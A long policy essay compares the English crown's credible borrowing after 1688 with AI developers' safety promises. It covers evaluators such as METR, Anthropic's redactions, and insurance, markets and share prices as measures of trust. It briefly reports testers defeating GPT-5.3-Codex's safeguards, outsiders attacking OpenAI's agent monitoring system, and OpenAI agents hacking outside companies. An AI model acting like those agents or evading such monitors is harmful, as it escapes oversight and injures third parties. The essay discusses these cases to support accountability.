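The charge has a sound economic basis. If getting approval for a model costs $40 million, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.2 percent of it, while a new company with $80 million spends half. The large developer may welcome the rule even if it does nothing for safety.

Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, so it stood to gain from rules that preserved its lead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

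Developers answer that they cannot slow down alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman began talking about pacing AI development after OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies. A common rule would let each developer keep a safety promise without falling behind the others. Sacks's advice to slow down and ask for nothing does not address that problem, and liability addresses it only for damage a developer could afford to pay for.

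The English case suggests that an alliance between creditors and a political party can make a government's promises safer while also winning the creditors a valuable privilege. In 1709 the Whig majority renewed the Bank of England's charter several years early, over strong Tory opposition, and extended the Bank's monopoly on issuing banknotes. The Bank's shareholders were the government's most prominent creditors, and more than two thirds of them were Whigs. The public got more reliable government borrowing but less competition in banking.

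But a safety rule need not come with a monopoly. Lawmakers can exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, or pay for their tests. They can also ask whether a proposed rule would have stopped or delayed any release by the company that proposed it. A rule that the sponsor already meets but its rivals cannot afford deserves more suspicion than one that would also require the sponsor to spend time and money.

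### When the coalition loses power

Trust that rests on a coalition can disappear at the next election. If the promise-holders' allies have a 70 percent chance of winning each election, they have only about a 24 percent chance of winning four in a row, so a lender who needs payment for several decades cannot rely on them. In the United States, support for strict federal rules on AI also comes mostly from one party. Senator Schiff and Representative Trahan, who wrote two of the three main bills, are Democrats, and the draft SAFE AI Act has a single Republican backer.

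The queen's twelve new peers changed how the House of Lords would use its powers without changing the powers themselves. New shareholders could likewise keep a developer's safety committee but fill it with people who never refuse a release.

Two things reduced the danger in Britain. The Whigs stayed in power for more than four decades after 1715, and Walpole made the debt less costly for their opponents by cutting the land tax, which the Tories hated, and relying more on customs and excise duties. These duties brought in 33 percent of tax revenue during the first of the two wars before 1714, 43 percent during the second, and 72 percent from 1714 to 1742. Peace caused some of this shift by reducing the need for a high land tax, but the shift also gave landowners less to gain from a default.

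A government could do something similar for AI by paying part of the cost of protecting model weights or testing new models. Developers and their investors would then have less reason to lobby against the safeguards, whichever party was in power.

Walpole's method was undemocratic in that many of the people who paid the new duties on ordinary goods had no vote. Stasavage finds a related pattern in eleven European states between 1789 and 1913. Making ministers answerable to parliament was associated with lower borrowing costs only where fewer than half of adult men could vote. Governments seem to have been the most trustworthy borrowers when they gave lenders more influence than they gave the taxpayers who had to repay the debt.

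With AI, unlike with sovereign debt, the public is exposed to the risk and a much smaller group profits most directly from taking it. More democratic control should therefore strengthen safety promises, provided voters care about them as much as about cheaper and better AI.

But people in other countries have no vote on American rules. Dutch investors in British debt had no vote in Britain either, and relied on the fact that a default would usually hurt British lenders too. Foreigners have similar protection against an AI catastrophe that would also reach the United States. They have much less protection when the harm would fall only on them. For example, the limit on mass surveillance that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon covered only Americans.

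## Outside bodies that can check and stop

The lenders' allies in Parliament could lose an election, as they did in 1710. The Bank of England could still protect lenders after such a loss, because it was a permanent organisation with its own money and a stake in the government's debts. This kind of arrangement is called delegation, which means giving a separate body with its own powers part of the job of carrying out or checking a promise.

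### How the Bank changed the lenders' position

The government promised the Bank £100,000 a year in return for the £1,200,000 that investors subscribed in 1694. The annual payment covered 8 percent interest and £4,000 for managing the loan. The Bank's owners were therefore creditors of the Crown, and a default would have wiped out the new company's main asset.

A king who cheated one group of goldsmiths could try to borrow from another, since no goldsmith gained by refusing to lend on the others' behalf. The Bank of England acted for more than a thousand investors. The government also came to rely on it for short-term loans and for handling its payments. Stasavage explains that after a default, the Bank might withhold revenue or organise a credit boycott.

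A penalty that arrives at once matters most to a borrower with a short horizon. The insecure king in the earlier example defaulted because he gained 10 and put a value of only about 4.7 on the trust he would lose. If the Bank can also impose an immediate loss, P, he repays as long as

G ≤ P + dB/(1 − d).

The king suffers the penalty P immediately, so he doesn't discount it, and a penalty of 5.3 is enough to make him pay. In wartime he also depends on next month's advance to pay his troops, so P is probably largest when he is least patient.

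The Bank could also partly solve the problem of shortfalls that Cox raised. In the earlier example, the lenders lost £30,000 unless the King, Commons and Lords all agreed to another tax. According to Stasavage, the Bank could take the £30,000 from other revenue it held, and the politicians could stop this only by agreeing on a new law, so deadlock would protect the lenders.

The evidence for this threat is indirect, because the Bank never had to carry it out to collect the funded debt. In its first years, the Bank was hardly strong enough to threaten anyone. In May 1696 it could not redeem its notes fully in coin.

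Parliament made sure the king could not use the Bank to escape parliamentary control over borrowing. The act of 1694 forbade the Bank to lend to the Crown against any revenue unless Parliament had authorised borrowing on it. The penalty was three times the sum lent, and a fifth of the penalty went to whoever reported the offence. A clerk who reported an illegal loan of £10,000 could earn £6,000.

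### A charter that expired

The Bank's charter was temporary. From 1705 the government could end it on a year's notice, but only if it repaid the whole loan. Broz and Grossman (2004), in *Paying for Privilege*, study the charter as a contract that both sides had reasons to reopen. Between 1697 and 1844 governments renewed it repeatedly, often well before it ran out, and usually took a loan or a payment in exchange. Two of these renewals came during wars. In 1742 the Bank lent £1.6 million without interest for an extension to 1764, and in 1800 it lent £3 million without interest for six years, although the existing charter had twelve years to run.

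If these bargains had broken down, the Bank would have lost its monopoly and the government its most dependable lender. But the bargains also meant that the Bank had to stay on good terms with the government it was supposed to restrain. In the 1790s its directors repeatedly complained to the prime minister, William Pitt, about the size of his demands, but they kept lending. In 1797 the Bank had to stop exchanging its notes for gold.

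A government could also take the Bank's powers away. Stasavage argues that delegation protects lenders only if people who oppose its reversal control at least one veto point. Where a ruler decides alone, a bank can even make lenders less safe by giving him an easy way to default that no court can challenge. In France, soon after Louis XIV's death, the Regent turned the private bank of the Scottish financier John Law into a royal bank in 1718 and overrode the protests of the high court in Paris. The bank issued far too many notes, and by the end of 1720 they were nearly worthless.

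In Britain, the Bank's friends needed the support of only one of the Crown, the Commons and the Lords to save it, although that did not fully reassure investors in 1710. This protection also gave the Bank little say over who governed. That June, several directors warned Queen Anne that dismissing more Whig ministers would damage public credit, but she went on to dismiss more of them.

### Seeing, publishing and stopping

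An outside body may be able to see evidence that a developer keeps from the public, publish its own view of that evidence, or stop the developer from going ahead. The bodies that now examine AI developers can see a good deal of this evidence and have some power to publish their views on it, but they cannot stop a developer from going ahead.

| Body | Who pays | Who grants access | What it can see | What it can publish | Can it stop a release? |
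|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | The developer | A great deal at Anthropic, less elsewhere | Its conclusions, minus what the developer redacts | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | Selected models and safeguards, often before release | Some results | No |
| Private auditors | Usually the developer | The developer | What the contract covers | What the contract allows | No |

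METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies also give it access and free use of their models. Its main income comes from donors, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so no developer can cut its budget. But after its testers defeated the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, the institute had no power to stop OpenAI from releasing the model.

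Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators besides METR: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on one AI company, but since December 2025 it has run a business group that helps customers adopt Anthropic's models. It therefore has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than a nonprofit that takes no fee.

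The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to turn such arrangements into a profession. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded it, and donors fund it. AVERI does not audit developers itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

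This scale would help distant outsiders, who cannot now easily tell a week of testing from a thorough investigation when both are called "independent". But it grades only how well an auditor can see, and even an auditor at the highest level could not hold back a model unless a law or contract made the release depend on the auditor's approval.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside examination of a developer so far. It measured how much AI was speeding up AI development. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards.

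Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details of the visit. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen members of staff. According to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from METR, they also saw:

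- measurements from the main stages of training, and the computing power each used;
- test scores of models that Anthropic had not released;
- the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work;
- forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not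 caused it.

Access to internal models made some difference even to this public estimate. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 before the calculation included the latest internal models. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration.

AI has probably sped up AI researchers much more than it has sped up progress. Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come from more computing power and better methods, and computing power is growing no faster than before. To double the overall rate of progress, methods must therefore improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, because raising labour productivity alone speeds up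 improvement in methods only by its square root. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in this project and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had redacted much of the direct evidence, so even a specialist at METR had to work out the answer from a simple model.

### What Anthropic removed

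Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it wrote that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It used that right to list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of progress in methods, possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

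Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also withdrew the part of the exercise in which METR was to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Outsiders who remember OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team will regret this, because the question was one of the few in the exercise with a numerical answer, and it bears directly on whether a company puts resources into the safety work it advertises.

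So readers still cannot check the main conclusion themselves. They can only trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is better to the extent that METR is competent and willing to say unwelcome things.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same visit produced evidence that METR will say such things. Anthropic had published a Risk Report in August, in which it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly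 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to the number 2, even though the gap is trivial as a measurement. Outsiders could not have known that the public wording was firmer than the private analysis, so this is the clearest case yet of an evaluator using its access to correct what the public had heard.

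Under the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the old rate, meaning two years of progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If more computing power and better methods together used to give a ninefold gain each year, double the rate would give an eighty-one-fold gain.

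In a securities filing at the beginning of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published on 5 November. In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and that it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The order of events suggests that publication put some pressure on Anthropic, but does not prove it. The company may already have been about to change the filing, and lawyers preparing a share sale have their own reasons for caution. Anthropic's stated basis for the change also leaves the August report uncorrected, since the company can maintain that the models it assessed then had not reached the threshold.

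### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

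Anthropic selects the reviewer after consulting the board, subject to the Trust's approval. The Trust can request a review even when the two conditions are not met. Anthropic requires that neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers have a financial interest in the company, and that the individual reviewers have no relatives, partners or housemates there. Reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions. They must keep secrets, but may otherwise publish what they like, including their opinion of the redactions.

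These terms are good on access and publication. The trigger is the weak point, because a developer owes a review only if it concludes that it has crossed the threshold. The November filing does not entirely settle the matter, because if Anthropic crossed the threshold based on models it has yet to build, it could argue that no current model is highly capable.

The company may also act before reviewers finish, because they get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

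So far, Anthropic has invited more scrutiny than its policy requires, and some of it has been critical. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the February report's section on automated research: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated.

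### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and its staff are too close to the industry. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing someone he had lived with or dated. METR discloses, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

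In another example, from the November work, one member of the team had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Dario Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, as a developer can remove its evaluators. The charge that METR is too friendly to developers is harder to sustain given its published record, which includes the reviews of May and November. Friendliness might still affect what METR chose not to pursue, which no published record could show.

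Even a candid evaluator may be unable to get a problem fixed. In 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs.

The Bank of England was much harder for a government to remove than METR is for Anthropic. The government first had to find the money to repay the Bank's loan, and then pass a law over the opposition of the Bank's supporters. Anthropic can end METR's access without paying anything or getting the agreement of anyone outside the company.

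### Who should write the standard?

An auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard. For AI developers, the closest thing to a standard is usually the company's own safety framework. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers procedure rather than results, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak policy.

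In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules, companies prepare accounts under them, and outside firms audit the accounts. An investor can compare two companies because neither chose its own definition of profit. Auditors can publish their findings but cannot shut a company down. The law gives them something close to that power by requiring listed companies to file audited accounts, so an auditor's refusal to sign does serious damage to the company.

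That system needed repeated repair. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, created a board to inspect auditors, and made listed companies pay a fee to support the accounting board.

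Separate rule-writers need political protection too. In 1993 the accounting board proposed that companities should count staff share options as a cost. Companies protested, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and the board retreated. It imposed the rule only in 2004, after the scandals had changed the politics. The board's formal independence did not help it when it had so few supporters, so Stasavage's condition applies to standard-setters as much as to banks.

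Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI is ready for auditing of this kind. Accountants know how to count cash, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and developers' claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra proposes that outside investigators work like scientists for now, testing their own hypotheses and publishing as much evidence as possible. Other experts could then judge the investigators as well as the developers, and could more easily spot investigators who were too friendly to developers.

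This argument is persuasive about the risk of losing control of AI, where a premature standard could reward companies for passing meaningless tests, but less so about simpler promises. An auditor can already establish whether a team received its share of computing power, whether a test took place before a release, or whether a promised safeguard was switched on. A standard could start with these checks and leave the harder judgements to investigators.

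Developers should help write it, because they know the most about the systems, but they should not have the deciding votes. Anthropic itself says that third parties should ultimately determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and paying clients

The most serious objection to publishing the evidence is that details of training methods could help a careless rival or a hostile government. Anthropic therefore has a real reason for its redactions, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything embarrassing. An official body with a legal right to the full evidence could judge which redactions were necessary. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, relays a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, much as Parliament demanded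 the king's accounts.

Expertise is scarce because the people able to judge these systems are the people developers want to hire. Two and a half METR staff spent eleven weeks on one question at one company. At that rate, covering five questions at each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take about 24 people working all year. That is tiny compared with the number of accountants, but it is a large share of the people now qualified. Better pay for evaluators would help, as would a waiting period before they could join a company they had examined.

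An auditor who depends on a client for fees has a reason to be lenient, as Andersen showed. Funding evaluators through donations avoids that problem, but donors can lose interest. An evaluator that takes no fee also still depends on the developer for access. A compulsory levy would be a steadier source of money. At 0.1 percent of revenue, a developer with sales of $20 billion would pay $20 million a year into a common fund, which a public body could use to appoint the evaluators.

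Until a law provides for that, a developer could at least make its evaluators harder to dismiss. It could promise by contract to end their access only with a year's public notice and the consent of a body like Anthropic's Trust, and to keep every record open to them during that year. The evaluators would still have no power to stop a release. But a developer that wanted less scrutiny would have to announce it a year ahead, while the evaluators still had full access and were free to publish their conclusions.

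## What could stand in for an interest rate

An evaluator with full access and freedom to publish can still offer only an opinion. The Crown's lenders risked money on theirs, so historians can infer something about what they believed from the prices they accepted. War and credit rationing distort those prices, but no measure of confidence in AI developers' safety promises is as good.

### Why lenders' beliefs left a price

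A lender in the 1690s could refuse to lend if he distrusted the government. If he lent and was wrong to trust it, he lost money, so he had good reason to find out what Parliament was likely to do. He could often sell his claim later, so doubts that arose after the loan also affected the claim's price. When bad news lowered that price, the buyer's return rose, and the government would probably have to offer a higher return on its next loan. Observers could therefore learn about lenders' doubts from prices and rates, without asking the lenders.

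The public is exposed to AI risk whether it trusts developers or not. Someone who distrusts OpenAI can cancel a ChatGPT subscription, but that does not protect them if a criminal uses an OpenAI model to attack their local hospital's computers.

A developer might weaken a safeguard and expose a billion people to a risk that each would want $10 a year to accept. If they could refuse the risk, as lenders could refuse to lend, the developer would have to pay them $10 billion a year or keep the safeguard. Since they cannot refuse, it pays them nothing, however much they distrust it. Their distrust affects the developer only if they act on it in some other way, such as by voting for stricter laws.

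Several existing measures might partly replace the missing price.

| Measure | Who makes the estimate | What they lose if they are wrong | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance terms | Insurers | Money, up to the policy's limit | Claims the developer would have to pay |
| Prediction markets and forecasts | Traders and forecasters | Money, play money or reputation | Whether an event will meet a written definition |
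| Safety ratings | Expert reviewers | Reputation | Policies and practices that reviewers can see |
| Opinion polls | Members of the public | Nothing | General attitudes to AI |
| Share prices | Investors | Money, up to what they invested | Expected profits |

### Insurers would rather not name a price

Insurance most resembles lending, because insurers choose which risks to accept and lose money if they misjudge them. An insurer that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of a $300 million claim needs a yearly premium of at least $3 million. If it cut the premium to $2 million after the developer installed a safeguard, outsiders would learn how much the insurer thought the safeguard was worth.

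No developer seems to publish a premium for insurance against catastrophic harm. The available figures show how much cover developers can get, which is not much. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source said the true figure was much lower. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared that sum with the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors. The cover equals at most half a percent of the money raised.

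In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

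Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether, a trend Jergler (2026) described in July in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. But Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI, while American ones concentrate on exclusions. According to EconoFact, insurers are cautious because they have no reliable record of past losses from which to predict future ones, and because they fear that the losses could be enormous.

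An insurance exclusion gives outsiders no price to observe, just as a refused loan has no interest rate. It is also weak evidence of trust in any one developer. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) discusses ordinary businesses that use AI for tasks such as drafting advertisements and screening job applicants. If such a business's policy excludes AI, the exclusion applies however careful the model's developer is. The exclusion would be informative if an insurer offered to remove it for customers whose developer had adopted a particular safeguard.

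Even a published premium would have a serious flaw. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so copyright lawsuits could raise a developer's premium while the danger to the public stayed the same.

### A forecast of 11 percent

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 11 cents, traders put the chance of the event at about 11 percent. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*, whose author runs a forecasting company, argues that these forecasts help people judge how much a piece of news matters. In 2026, for example, the forecast chance of an American recession rose from about 25 to 35 percent when war closed the Strait of Hormuz. A good market on whether a developer will keep a safety promise could similarly show whether a change to the developer's policy had made people trust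 the promise less.

One small market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, did concern a named promise. Traders bet on whether the security requirements in Anthropic's 2023 policy would make the company pause for at least a month. The estimated probability was 21 percent in one snapshot and 11 percent in a later one. But the traders used play money, and there seem to have been only 29 of them. The outcome also depended on whether the person who wrote the question and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, could agree on it.

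The larger problem is that a low chance of a pause can mean either trust or distrust, since a developer that has its security ready in time keeps its promise without pausing.

| What traders believe | Chance that security is late | Chance that Anthropic then pauses | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well prepared and honest | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| Anthropic is badly prepared and will break its word | 55% | 20% | 11% |

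The market price would be the same in both cases, although the first group of traders trusts the promise completely and the second expects Anthropic to break it four times out of five.

Changes in a developer's terminology also make forecasts harder to interpret. FutureSearch, the company run by the author of the Asterisk article, has forecast whether Anthropic will determine by May 2027 that a model requires its ASL-4 level of protection. Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research named no model, so FutureSearch concluded that the statement did not directly count. It thought Anthropic would most probably meet the definition by formally adopting equivalent safeguards. Two forecasters who agree on everything Anthropic will do could still give different answers because they disagree about which safeguards are equivalent.

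No sizeable real-money market on whether a developer will keep a named safety promise seems to exist.

### Grades and polls

Safety ratings at least come from people who have studied the developers. In the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports these scores and adds that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

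The reviewers risk their reputations but no money, and they depend partly on what the companies choose to tell them. According to Fortune (2025), the previous edition relied on public material and a survey that only five of the eight companies answered. An overall grade also combines too many things to measure belief in one promise. Anthropic came first overall less than five months after dropping its promise to pause, and OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers.

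Polls do reach the people to whom the promises were made, but respondents lose nothing by guessing, and the questions are usually too broad. Answers to the question of whether AI is developing too fast, for example, don't reliably show whether people trust developers' safety promises. A translator who expects developers to keep every promise may say yes because she fears for her job. A man with an incurable disease may think the promises worthless and still say no, because he hopes AI will find a treatment. A question about trust in AI companies is a little closer, but the answers will also reflect views on privacy, wages and the companies' owners.

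Pollsters could ask people how likely they think a named company is to do a specific thing by a certain date. Since few people have heard of any particular safety promise, most would answer from their general impression of the company. The change in their answers after a well-publicised breach might be more informative than the answers themselves.

### Why a share price can rise when a promise goes

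Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026. Their price has the main virtues of an interest rate, because investors choose to buy the shares, can lose money and can sell at any time. But they are buying a share of Anthropic's profits, so the price does not directly measure whether they expect the company to keep its safety commitments.

Suppose a company worth $1,200 billion drops a promise that would have cost $12 billion to keep. This raises the expected harm to the public by $40 billion, of which the company expects to pay only $2 billion in damages. Its shares should rise by $10 billion, or 0.8 percent. Investors would be pricing the company correctly, because the other $38 billion of harm falls on people who do not own it. In a catastrophe, limited liability widens the gap between the public's losses and the shareholders', since shareholders cannot lose more than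 they invested.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets Anthropic's valuations beside the history of its promise to pause. The company was worth $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion when it removed the promise in February 2026, and $965 billion when it began the paperwork for its share sale. The article does not claim that one caused the other, and rapid growth in sales is a more obvious explanation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many people who followed the company closely had concluded that it had broken its commitments. Investors still went on to value Anthropic at more than twice as much.

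Keeping a promise can lower a company's market value. When the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for insisting on its usage limits, a market that tracked the company's expected value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. It recovered within a day or two, partly because Anthropic seemed likely to win in court. The traders were estimating how much the penalty would cost the company and had no reason to consider whether the limits protected anyone.

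A developer's share price does not always fall when the developer accepts a cost for safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic said on 30 November it had delayed training its next model, and that its shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but they may also have been responding to the proposal for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, or to rumours that weekend that its AI had found a way to defeat encryption.

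Other forces move the shares just as much. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that the shares fell about 10 percent, to $87.28, on their second day of trading, as technology shares dropped generally. On 24 November they fell below the $83 at which Anthropic had first sold them (Dina 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Reuters also cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30 percent of the shares by the end of the year. Such funds buy whatever is in the index, regardless of what their managers think of Anthropic.

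Investors take some interest in safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes treats rogue AI as a real investment risk, which could hurt shareholders through lawsuits or tighter regulation. This gives investors a reason to care about harm the company will be held accountable for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

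OpenAI has no public share price yet, though Reuters mentions a possible listing next year. Neither company appears to have a widely traded ordinary bond, which might seem a better match for royal debt. Anthropic did issue notes that investors could exchange for shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of Anthropic's $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 came from revaluing those notes as the company's value rose, so the notes' value followed that of the shares. The price of an ordinary bond would reflect how likely Anthropic was to repay its lenders, which it could do even if it broke all its safety promises.

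### A contract on one promise

A better measure would be a contract tied to a single promise that strangers can check. The hacking test described earlier, with its 5 percent limit, would be suitable. A contract for 2027 could pay out as follows, but any breach during the year would override the last two rows.

| What happens in 2027 | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a model that scored above 5 percent and has not since passed | $100 |
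| The developer releases a model without a published result at least seven days earlier | $100 |
| The developer withdraws or weakens the promise | $100 |
| A model scores above 5 percent, and the developer holds it back until it passes or the year ends | Nothing |
| No model scores above 5 percent, and there is no breach | The purchase price |

If the contract costs $30, the seller deposits the other $70, and each side gets its money back in the last case. The refund removes the ambiguity found in the market on Anthropic's pause, because years in which the promise was easy to keep no longer count. A price of $30 therefore means traders see about a 30 percent chance that the developer will break or drop the promise once it becomes hard to keep. The third row matters because developers have more often rewritten their promises than openly broken them.

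The price would inform outsiders but would not by itself restrain the developer. To restrain itself, the developer could sell the contracts. If it sold five million at $30, it would receive $150 million and pay out $500 million after a breach, for a loss of $350 million. If a model failed and the developer held it back, the developer would keep the $150 million as a reward for accepting the delay. These sums are too small to restrain the largest companies. By Mowshowitz's figure, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would take in $350 million in about two days.

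An insurer could sell a similar guarantee. It would pay a fixed sum into a public fund after a breach, then recover the money from the developer. Without that right of recovery, the policy would protect the developer from the consequences of a breach. The premium would reflect both the chance of a breach and the chance that the developer could not repay. A breach alone would trigger payment, so nobody would have to prove that AI had caused any damage. EconoFact identifies proving this as a difficulty with ordinary exclusions.

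The most immediate weakness would be thin trading. If the promise becomes costly to keep only one year in ten, traders will usually get their money back and earn nothing for their research, so few will trade. A developer could then make itself look trustworthy by quietly selling a few contracts at a low price. A foundation or government could attract more traders, at a yearly cost, by paying interest on deposits and funding someone to buy and sell at all times.

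Disputes are also likely, especially over whether a new version of the promise is weaker. The contract should name an arbiter whom the developer neither pays nor appoints, and require a decision, with reasons, within two weeks. Some cases would still be hard to judge, so traders would partly be betting on how the arbiter would rule.

The developer's own staff and the testers know most about a coming breach. Their trades would make the price more accurate, but they could also profit from causing the breach or leaking the results. A commenter on *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* warned that leaks through prediction markets make organisations guard their information more closely. The contract should therefore bar insiders from trading, even if that makes the price less accurate.

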